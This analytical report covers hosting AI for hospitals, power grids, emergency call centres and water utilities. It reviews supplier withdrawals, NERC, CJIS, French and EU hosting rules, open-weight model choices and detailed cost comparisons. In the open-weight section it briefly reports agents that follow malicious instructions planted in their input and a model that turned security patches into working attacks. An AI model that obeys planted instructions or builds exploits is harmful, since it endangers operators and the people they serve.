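In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian company with a large refinery and more than 6,000 filling stations, because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of it. Within days, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other office services. India had not imposed the sanctions, and Nayara said it had paid for its licences in full. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. Nayara could have prevented the interruption by using software it could run without Microsoft's permission, but not merely by keeping its data in India.

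In another, disputed case, the Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court itself.

Suppliers also withdraw service under their own policies. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after press reports of mass surveillance. The same month, Anthropic stopped selling to companies whose majority owners are in countries it does not serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate.

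None of these customers was a hospital, power grid or emergency service that lost its AI. The cases show that a supplier can withdraw quickly and for reasons unrelated to the quality of its product, but they don't show how often this would harm an essential service. For most operators, an ordinary business decision like Bayer's closure of its radiology platforms is probably the greater risk. Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, an order from the American government could also cause a withdrawal.

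### Grid rules that block the cloud without mentioning it

NERC's security standards, known as CIP, classify the computer systems that support the high-voltage grid as low, medium or high impact. They cover a system if its failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. An AI tool that ranks alarms in a transmission control room might therefore be covered, while one that forecasts next week's demand probably would not be.

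Tom Alrich writes in *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* that no CIP requirement bans the cloud. The drafters, who worked between 2010 and 2012, assumed that every system would be on site, so they wrote the rules around physical devices. In the cloud, a program moves between many machines and sometimes between data centres. To prove compliance, the provider might have to document every machine that had run the program during a three-year audit period. For a security monitoring service, it would have to do so for more than 50 requirements. Alrich expects no provider to agree to this.

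NERC's *Standard Authorization Request (SAR)* (2024), which sets out the plan to revise the standards, acknowledges that the standards' reliance on physical assets prevents compliant cloud use for some systems. The standards come close to banning cloud use for medium- and high-impact systems. Around 2017, an auditor told Alrich that he had made a large utility stop using a cloud-based security service it had used for years. The utility replaced it with a less capable on-premises product, and the auditor believed this left its control centres less well protected.

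The rules are looser for low-impact systems. Folkerth (2026), in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services*, reports that some smaller companies run the control centres for their power plants in the cloud. When these companies grow past 1,500 megawatts, their systems become medium impact and the stricter rules apply. A company that passes this threshold by buying another wind farm could therefore have to move its AI on site.

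Since January 2024, utilities have also been able to store sensitive information about medium- and high-impact systems, such as network diagrams, in the cloud. Faulhefer (2026), in *BCSI in the Cloud*, summarises the approach as encrypting the data, keeping control of the keys and managing who can use them. This works better for storage than for AI, because a model generally needs the unencrypted diagram to answer questions about it. NERC's *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Meeting* (2024) identifies this as an unsolved problem for online software in general.

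NERC's planned solution is a parallel set of standards, the 100-series. A utility would have to use the new standards for any system with a cloud component. It could keep the old standards for its other systems or use the new ones for everything. NERC wants to permit cloud use without requiring it. The drafters have to consider risks, including those related to "blackstart" (restarting the grid after a total blackout).

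Folkerth's March timetable scheduled a first ballot for September 2026. By August, NERC had only released drafts of some standards for informal comment, according to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series*. On 25 November, Faulhefer still described the series as proposed.

A separate reform is further along. T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid* reports that FERC approved 11 revised standards that allow virtualisation, in which one physical machine runs several simulated computers. They take effect on 1 July 2028, though utilities can adopt them earlier, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026). This should make it easier for a utility to run AI and other programs on its own shared hardware, but solving the cloud problem requires the 100-series.

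### Police records and French patient data

An emergency call centre's AI may have to follow the FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024) if it handles police data, such as a person's criminal record. The policy sets minimum requirements, which also apply to contractors, but does not ban outside hosting. The Texas Department of Public Safety reports that version 6.1, released in June 2026, expands the guidance on federally authorised clouds.

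Whether the AI must run on the operator's own premises depends mostly on who can reach unencrypted data. AWS quotes an older version of the policy that applied the same test to physical data centres, clouds and mixtures of the two. Some cloud staff might not need fingerprint checks, depending on the service and who held the encryption keys. An AI that reads criminal records needs them unencrypted, so a call centre would find it harder to justify a cloud AI than encrypted cloud storage.

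The policy would still apply if the centre used its own server. The California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin 2026-ISRS-001* (2026) lists duties to scan for security weaknesses at least monthly and to arrange maintenance or spare parts for critical components within a recovery time the agency sets. Unlike most hosting rules, the spare-parts duty directly concerns restoring service. A vendor's claim to be "CJIS certified" warrants distrust because no central certification exists, according to Knox Systems' *CJIS Compliance Levels*. State agencies carry out the audits.

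France regulates the host more directly. A company that hosts patient data for a hospital needs a certificate called HDS. The current rules require the company to store the data in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and to disclose its exposure to foreign laws. They do not require European ownership, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have obtained certificates. A hospital that hosts only its own data does not need a certificate.

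SecNumCloud, a stricter qualification from the French cybersecurity agency, also covers governing law. The host must be based in the EU and store and process data there. Shareholders based outside the EU may hold no more than 24% each and 39% together. Most private companies can choose whether to use a qualified host, but a 2024 law requires French state bodies to protect particularly sensitive data in commercial clouds from access by foreign authorities.

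Even SecNumCloud qualification does not make a service technically independent. In December 2025 S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, obtained the qualification for a cloud built on Google's technology. S3NS runs the service itself, so Google cannot simply switch it off. If Google stopped supplying updates, the cloud would keep running, but its security and features would gradually fall behind.

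### The EU's proposed sovereignty levels

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed EU-wide rules for public bodies that buy cloud services. Its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) argues that keeping data in Europe gives only partial protection, because decisions made abroad could still interrupt a service. Three non-European companies control more than 70% of the European cloud market. The proposal creates four assurance levels, which Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) describes in detail.

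| Level | Main conditions | Demand it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | Data location |
| 2 | Operating staff in the EU too; safeguards against foreign access and sanctions; source-code audits of foreign software | Data location and, partly, governing law |
| 3 | Provider owned and controlled in the EU, with exceptions for approved countries | Governing law |
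| 4 | No exceptions for foreign ownership; provider controls all the software | Governing law and control over changes |

At level 4, the cloud provider controls the software, so it could still update or withdraw the AI against the wishes of the hospital or water company using it. Inside Global Tech also lists no condition that the service must keep running when the customer's connection fails. An operator using the most sovereign cloud in Europe could still lose its AI if a digger cut the cable.

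The rules would apply mainly to the public sector. Within a year of the law's entry into force, each member state would have to identify the public activities that help preserve public order in sectors such as energy, health, transport and water, and assign them level 2, 3 or 4. Other public bodies would need level 1. If an assessment required a public body to switch clouds, it would have at most 12 months to do so. It could make an exception if no recognised service met its needs and no reasonable alternative existed. Private utilities and hospitals could carry out similar assessments, which the Commission could later make compulsory in some sectors.

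Euronews (2026) reports that the industry association CCIA Europe calls the proposal discriminatory because non-EU suppliers could not meet some levels. That is largely true of levels 3 and 4, since an American company cannot become European-owned by improving its security. But the Commission expects most public services to need only levels 1 and 2, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. A more practical concern is that a hospital might have to leave a reliable foreign cloud for a smaller European one within a year. The assessments have to consider the risk of disruption, so they should count the risk of switching clouds as well as the risk of a foreign order.

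| Rule | Does it ban outside hosting? | Main obstacle to outside hosting |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's CIP standards | No | Utilities cannot prove compliance for some medium- and high-impact systems |
| FBI policy | No | The agency has to control access to unencrypted data |
| French HDS certificate | No | The host must be certified and store data in the European Economic Area |
| SecNumCloud | No | Hosts under foreign control cannot qualify |
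| Cloud and AI Development Act (proposed) | No | Public bodies would have to use a host with the required level |

### Four ways to host the same AI

A public AI service runs in the supplier's data centres alongside many other customers' work. A dedicated cloud region is a separate set of data centres reserved for one customer or a group of customers, such as government agencies. A vendor appliance is a machine on the operator's site that comes with the AI installed. An operator can also run an open-weight model on servers it owns.

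| | Public service | Dedicated region | Vendor appliance | Open-weight model on owned servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can update the model? | Supplier | Supplier, often on an agreed schedule | Vendor, unless the operator can refuse | Operator |
| Who can withdraw it? | Supplier, or a government with power over it | Supplier, or a government with power over it | Vendor, if the licence needs renewal | In practice, only the operator |
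| What can the operator inspect? | Outputs | Outputs and usually more of the logs | Outputs and local logs | Weights, outputs and logs, but rarely the training data |
| What survives a cut cable? | Nothing | Nothing, unless a second line works | The AI, until a licence or login expires | The AI, if its data and sign-in are also local |

Contracts can change some of these answers. Customers of a public AI service can often choose a fixed version of a model, but only until the supplier retires it. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. With only 60 days' notice, a hospital that needs three months to test a replacement would have to start testing before the notice arrived or manage without the tool for about a month.

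An operator using an appliance can ask for a licence that works without a connection to the vendor, the right to refuse updates, and a copy of the software held by a third party in case the vendor closes. Without such terms, an appliance may protect the data well but give the operator little more control than a public service would.

Owning the weights gives the operator the most control, but it does not make the model understandable. Engineers can test a fixed copy as often as they like and be sure that nobody has changed it between tests, but they cannot tell from its billions of weights how it will behave in an unusual emergency.

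### Which open-weight models can operators use?

The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers such as Moonshot, which released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can more easily tune a model to tests they have seen, so the gap on private tests may better predict how the models compare on unfamiliar work.

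A delay of several months matters little for many tasks. A model that could summarise outage reports well enough in spring can still do so in winter. Load forecasting and fault detection mostly use small specialised models that run on an ordinary server, so operators do not have to decide whether to use Chinese weights for them.

Size can be a greater obstacle. Tunguz gives the size of Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion parameters. The memory needed just to store them is

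memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

At four bits per parameter, the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3, needs 1,400 gigabytes of memory and a large server with several specialised chips. A model with 30 billion parameters needs 15 gigabytes and fits on a single good graphics card. OpenAI designed its larger open-weight model of 2025, gpt-oss-120b, to run on one 80-gigabyte chip. A small water utility is therefore more likely to use a modest model than Kimi K3.

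Whether an operator may use Chinese weights depends on what kind of organization it is and where it operates. In January 2025, Taiwan told government agencies and critical infrastructure operators not to use products from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. In the United States, the annual defence act for 2026 directed the Defense Department to exclude DeepSeek's AI from its systems, and states including Texas and New York bar DeepSeek from government devices. Private hospitals and utilities appear to face no general federal ban, but a federal contract or state rule could still impose its own.

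Many bans were a response to apps that send data to China. Running a disconnected copy of the weights prevents that, but the model itself may still behave badly. In September 2025, NIST's AI testing centre found that AI agents using a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than agents using leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. Newer models may do better, so operators need to test the version they intend to use. Europe's proposed level 4 would also bar foreign control over the development of software components. If model weights count as a component, a provider might have to maintain its own version of a Chinese or American model, or choose a European one.

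Operators that cannot accept a Chinese model have alternatives from OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral. These may be less capable than the leading Chinese models, but a utility should compare them on its own work. If a Chinese model and an alternative both answer 98% of questions about the utility's maintenance manuals correctly, a higher score on general benchmarks matters little.

### When the cloud is the safer place

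*The emerging risk of NOT using cloud services*, published by ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee the American grid, argues that avoiding the cloud can itself be a risk. It gives the example of security software, where products that run entirely on site are becoming less capable and more expensive than cloud versions. A large cloud provider can also keep copies in several places, while a small utility may have one server room, one power supply and one person who knows how the system works.

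A single local server can easily be no more reliable than the cloud. Having a spare and someone who can install it makes more difference than the server's location. Suppose a local server fails once every three years and a replacement part takes five days to arrive. Downtime then averages 40 hours a year, almost as much as the 43.8 hours from a cloud service with 99.5% availability. If the operator keeps a spare server on site and can switch to it in four hours, the average falls to 1.3 hours a year.

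Slow patching is also becoming more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. A cloud provider can patch thousands of machines in a day, but a hospital with only one AI engineer may have to wait until that person returns from holiday. Disconnecting the server from the network protects it better against remote attacks, but someone still has to bring updates in by hand and check them.

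The US energy department's guidance of 1 December 2026 leaves the choice open. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026) explains that the guidance is voluntary and does not present the cloud as suitable for every industrial use, and that its assessment ends in a formal decision on whether to proceed. For AI, that decision should depend on how long the service can operate on its fallback. A water company whose pumps run safely on fixed rules can use a cloud model to save electricity and go without it for a week. If staff could not keep the water safe for an hour without the AI, the company would need either a local copy and trained people to maintain it, or a better fallback before it used the AI.

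## What do these requirements cost?

The law requires people who can supervise the AI, check it and work without it more often than it requires a server on the operator's premises. Wages can therefore cost more than equipment, and operators who run AI on-premises usually do so by choice and have to justify the cost.

### Where the money goes

| Cost | What causes it |
|---|---|
| Hardware | A decision to host AI locally, which grid security rules or a continuity plan may force |
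| Duplicate hardware | Continuity duties, such as those in NIS2 or NERC's rule on backup control centres |
| Power and cooling | Local hosting, and backup-power rules for some emergency networks and call centres |
| Staff | The AI Act's duty to assign competent overseers, and the repairs and security updates that come with local hosting |
| Validation after each model update | Duties to monitor the AI, and England's clinical safety standards |
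| Practice in manual work | Emergency-planning rules for hospitals, and any continuity plan that relies on staff |

Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, priced a machine with four Nvidia B200 chips at $16 an hour, in line with what cloud companies charged for such chips in mid-2026. That comes to $11,520 for 30 days, and a duplicate machine doubles the cost. The machine can run GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model. It draws about 6 kilowatts, and cooling adds about 3 more. At the paper's Taiwanese industrial rate, electricity costs about $870 a month, a small part of the total.

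An engineer costs more than the machine. The FCC values a software developer's time at $92.44 an hour, or about $14,800 for a 160-hour month. At that rate, having someone on duty day and night would cost about $66,600 a month.

Validation is harder to price, and the main cost comparisons leave it out. Suppose that after each update, clinicians spend ten minutes checking each of 200 AI-written notes and an engineer spends 40 hours on tests, all at $100 an hour. Each update then costs about $7,000, or about $28,000 a year for four updates. If the clinicians find no serious errors in the 200 notes, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1.5%. Lowering that limit to 0.5% would require checking 600 notes and finding no serious errors, which would take 100 hours of clinicians' time.

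Giving each call-taker one eight-hour day a year to practise without AI would cost a 12-position emergency call centre about $11,700 in overtime to cover their shifts, more than a third of the annual price of the AI software. This estimate uses figures from *Next Generation 9-1-1 (NG911) Cost Study* (2026) by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. The study puts overtime for a call-taker at $36.59 an hour and the software at $32,000 a year, and its staffing ratio gives a centre of this size about 40 call-takers.

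Keeping spare staff on duty is far more expensive. In the earlier storm example, a centre whose AI failed needed three more call-takers. Filling those three seats all year would cost about $641,000 at the median wage, before benefits, or 20 times the price of the software.

### When does local hosting break even?

AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. A local server costs much the same however many tokens it processes. The two options cost the same when

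monthly tokens = fixed monthly cost ÷ (service price per token − local running cost per token).

Suppose a hospital has 600 clinicians who each see 20 patients a day, and its AI scribe uses 6,000 tokens per visit. The scribe would use 2.16 billion tokens in 30 days. If local hosting has a fixed cost of $30,000 a month and saves $3 per million tokens, the hospital would save only about $6,500 of that cost each month. It would need to use 10 billion tokens a month to break even.

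Prices from 2026 lead to a similar answer. One machine and one engineer cost about $26,300 a month. The machine's rental price includes electricity, so processing more tokens adds almost no cost. At the prices Peng and colleagues list, a million tokens costs an average of $1.90 for GLM-5.2 as an online service and $8.33 for Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable closed model. These averages assume that 5,000 of the 6,000 tokens are input, such as the transcript, and 1,000 are output.

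A second machine adds $11,520 a month. Putting it at a second site adds perhaps $3,700, based on the FCC's estimates of $700 for rack space and $3,000 for an extra connection in emergency-call networks.

| Local design | Fixed cost per month | Break-even against GLM-5.2 service | Break-even against Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | $26,300 | 13.8 billion tokens | 3.2 billion |
| Two servers, one site | $37,800 | 19.9 billion | 4.5 billion |
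| Two servers, two sites | $41,500 | 21.9 billion | 5.0 billion |

The hospital is below every break-even point. It would pay about $4,100 a month for the GLM-5.2 service or $18,000 for Opus. A single server would be cheaper than Opus if it needed less than 70 hours of an engineer's time a month. A hospital that already employs suitable engineers might manage that, but one that has to hire its first probably could not.

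Model quality can matter more than any of these prices. The hospital produces 360,000 notes a month. If a weaker local model made clinicians spend ten more seconds correcting each note, they would spend an extra 1,000 hours a month on corrections. At $100 an hour, that is $100,000, more than twice the cost of the most expensive design in the table.

### Why do published comparisons disagree?

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how heavily the hardware will be used. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) found that local hosting paid for itself in 0.3 to 69.3 months, depending on the models compared. Small models that run on a $2,000 graphics card paid for themselves soonest. But the calculation assumes that the hardware runs at full capacity throughout business hours, and it counts only the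 chips and their electricity, not staff.

It also assumes two output tokens for every input token, which favours local hosting because services charge more for output. Medical work often uses more input than output. In *Generative AI costs in large healthcare systems, an example in revenue cycle*, billing tasks used 2,195 to 3,365 input tokens and 100 output tokens. With the scribe's mix of tokens, the average price of GPT-5 in Pan and colleagues' study would fall from $7.08 to $2.71 per million tokens, and a local server would take more than two and a half times as long to pay for itself.

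*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measured how much more each token costs when a server is underused. On the same two Nvidia H100 chips, the model Mixtral 8x7B cost $15.25 per million output tokens when one request arrived per second, but $0.87 when 25 did. The hospital would be near the expensive end. Its 12,000 daily visits, spread over ten hours, average one every three seconds. Each visit's request is about eight times as long as those in Patil's test, so the daytime load is roughly equivalent to 2.6 test requests per second, and the server would be almost idle at night.

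Some very low cost estimates leave out hardware or assume very heavy use of it. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) gives a cost of $0.001 to $0.005 per million tokens for electricity alone. By its own figures, hardware adds about ten times as much. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), a study of radiology reports, includes hardware but spreads the cost over 4,500 reports an hour for 4,000 hours a year. That is 18 million reports a year, far more than a single hospital is likely to write.

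Local hosting can be much cheaper at very high volume. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) estimates that a large conversational assistant would cost about $6 million a year through a commercial service and $200,000 on its owner's hardware. The $200,000 excludes engineers, but the difference would pay for more than 30 of them at the FCC's rate. The two options cost almost the same in *Intelligent documentation in medical education*, at about 3.7 cents per report for a local Qwen model and 3.2 cents for the commercial Claude 3.5 Haiku.

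Peng and colleagues also measured how much of a developer's work went into repairs. One software developer worked for 28 days with Claude Opus through Anthropic's service, then for 28 days with GLM on local hardware. Computing cost $8,785 with Claude. The local machine cost $2,560 if colleagues shared it, or $10,752 if it was reserved for one person. But repairs made up 74.9% of the developer's code changes in the local period, compared with 45.9% in the Claude period.

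Shared local hosting cost 40.1% less than Claude, and a reserved machine cost 43.8% more, after including overheads and repair time valued at a Taiwanese wage of $35 an hour. If repair time were valued at the FCC's $92.44 an hour, the saving from shared hosting would fall to about 14%. The evidence comes from one developer, who was also one of the researchers, and the coding tool changed along with the model. All three researchers work for Pegatron, a hardware manufacturer, yet they found a reserved machine to be the most expensive option.

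Experience in hospitals is more limited. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* describes a German university hospital that provided a local model for 322 users. Of the 91 who answered a survey, 70.3% were happy with its reliability and speed. However, the study reports that the system required expensive hardware and a lot of engineering work and energy, and concludes that individual university hospitals cannot compete with the infrastructure of companies such as OpenAI.

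A hospital may still want local hosting to protect patient data or control updates, and these comparisons help show how much that would cost.

### What do regulators expect their rules to cost?

Axios' *Cyber crackdown could cost hospitals billions* (2026) reports a government estimate that the proposed US health security rule, which sets a 72-hour target for restoring critical systems, would cost roughly $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion a year afterwards. More than 100 organisations, led by an association of health IT executives, asked the government to withdraw the rule because of its cost and timetable.

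Hospitals would pay only part of that. DLA Piper (2025) splits the government's estimate into about $4.6 billion for regulated organisations, which include insurers and suppliers as well as hospitals, and another $4.6 billion for the sponsors of health plans, such as employers. The rule also covers encryption and scanning for threats, so the total is a poor measure of what continuity alone would cost.

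The FCC estimates that its 2026 rules on emergency-call networks will cost far less, about $2.1 million in one-time costs and $3 million a year for the whole country. It expects only about 15 companies to need new routes for calls. Each would spend $40,000 on routers and $120,000 a year on a second path. About 25 would need backup equipment at another site, which would cost $8,000 each plus $8,400 a year for space. The total is low partly because the FCC believes most companies already take these precautions.

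Companies had expected much higher costs. Intrado, which runs emergency-call networks, estimated $75 million for labour under the original proposal, and the network company Lumen estimated $10 million for just two service areas. The FCC considers both figures out of date because it has since reduced the requirements.

The FCC's cost estimate is also inconsistent. Its total includes a one-time cost of $200,000 and $260,000 a year for work on exchanging calls between networks, but another paragraph gives those amounts for each of about 25 companies. If the per-company amounts were right, the rules would cost about $9.3 million a year.

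Either way, the FCC's case for the rules would hold if they saved one life a year, because it uses a standard government value of $14.2 million for preventing one death. At $3 million a year, saving one life roughly every five years would justify the recurring cost. The FCC did not measure how many deaths outages cause, and it acknowledges that quantitative estimates of the benefits are sparse.

### How does that compare with the cost of downtime?

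The clearest figures for hospital losses come from cyberattacks. Scripps Health, a California hospital group, reported that a ransomware attack in May 2021 cost it $112.7 million, including $91.6 million in lost revenue. The disruption lasted about four weeks, so the losses averaged roughly $4 million a day. The insurance analytics company Parametrix used a model, rather than company accounts, to estimate that the CrowdStrike outage caused $1.94 billion in direct losses at the largest American healthcare companies.

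Both events disabled far more than AI, and there appears to be no comparable measurement for losing an AI tool alone. An operator therefore has to make its own estimate:

expected annual loss = outages per year × hours per outage × cost per hour.

It can then add the yearly cost of each precaution to the loss that would remain, and choose the lowest total.

If each visit during an outage of the hospital's scribe takes five more minutes because the clinician has to type the note, then at 1,200 visits an hour and $100 per clinician hour, an outage costs $10,000 per clinic hour. The clinics are open ten hours a day, so only ten of every 24 hours of downtime incur this cost. The table applies this estimate to three designs from the earlier availability calculation and includes $28,000 a year for validating a second model.

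| Design | Downtime per year | Expected annual loss | Added cost per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cloud model service | 49.9 hours | $208,000 | None | $208,000 |
| Two cloud services, 10% of failures shared | 10.7 hours | $45,000 | $28,000 | $73,000 |
| One cloud service and a local server | 3.8 hours | $16,000 | $344,000 | $360,000 |

On these assumptions, the second cloud service costs much less than the downtime it prevents, while the local server costs more. For a tool in use day and night, the local server would be a better choice than the second cloud service only if each hour of downtime cost at least about $46,000. A smaller model on cheaper hardware would lower that threshold.

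Including the risk of death changes the calculation. Suppose a hospital's deterioration alert fails unnoticed for one night a year, with a 0.5% chance of a preventable death each time. At the FCC's $14.2 million per death, the expected loss is $71,000 a year. That would easily justify test patients and a yearly drill, but not a $344,000 server. The 0.5% is the weakest part of this estimate because nobody has measured it. If the real figure were 5%, the expected loss would be $710,000 a year and the server might be worth buying.

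An average can also be misleading when a single outage could be disastrous. A small hospital might survive losing $100,000 every year but not $5 million once every 50 years, although the expected annual loss is the same. Much of the harm from an outage also falls on patients and callers, so an operator that counts only its own losses will spend too little on fallbacks. This is a good argument for requiring fallbacks by law.

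### Who pays at small hospitals, utilities and call centres?

Fixed costs are higher per visit for small operators. One server and one engineer cost the large hospital about 7 cents per visit, spread over 360,000 visits a month. At a rural hospital with 20 clinicians working at the same pace, they would cost $2.19 per visit. The rural hospital could buy the tokens it needs through the Opus service for only $600 a month, so it is likely to use the cloud and rely on clinicians to write notes during an outage.

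Small call centres also pay more for equipment and software. NTIA assumes that they pay 110% of the standard price, while large centres pay 80% because they can negotiate discounts. It leaves AI software out of its estimates for small centres, reasoning that they lack the budget and the need for it. A centre without AI doesn't need a fallback for it, but also has no software to take routine calls when a storm fills the queue.

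For a water utility with 1,000 households, a $26,300 monthly bill would add about $26 per household each month. Utilities this size rarely need to spend that much, because pumps can run on fixed rules and many utilities already have the equipment for it. The main expense is maintaining that equipment and paying someone who knows how to use it. The danger is that a utility that buys AI will stop doing both to save money.

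Sharing can reduce the cost of local hosting. Thirty rural hospitals with 20 clinicians each would together have the same workload as the large hospital. If they shared two servers at two sites, each would pay about $1,400 a month instead of $26,300. This is still more than twice the price of the Opus service, but the group would control updates. Sharing would not protect a hospital whose own internet connection failed, and one bad update could affect all 30 unless the group tested it at one hospital first.

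Operators can also buy together without sharing a server. NTIA observes that when local authorities choose their own emergency-call networks, they have less purchasing power than under a statewide contract and pay more to connect the different systems. A joint contract could also include terms that a small operator could not get alone, such as the right to refuse an update.

Public money can cover some of these costs. The federal Rural Health Transformation Program provides $50 billion to states over five years, and they can spend part of it on information technology and cybersecurity. State revolving funds lend to water utilities, and fees on phone bills pay for much of the 911 system. NTIA estimates that finishing the move to Next Generation 911 will cost $5.8 billion to $9.3 billion, but it does not assume that a federal grant program will help pay for it.

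The water funds pay for construction and equipment but not routine operating costs, and operators have to pay for engineers, validation and manual practice every year. Call centres are replacing equipment with online subscriptions, which NTIA expects to lower their initial costs but raise their recurring ones. A small operator that receives a one-off grant could therefore buy a server but have nobody to maintain it.
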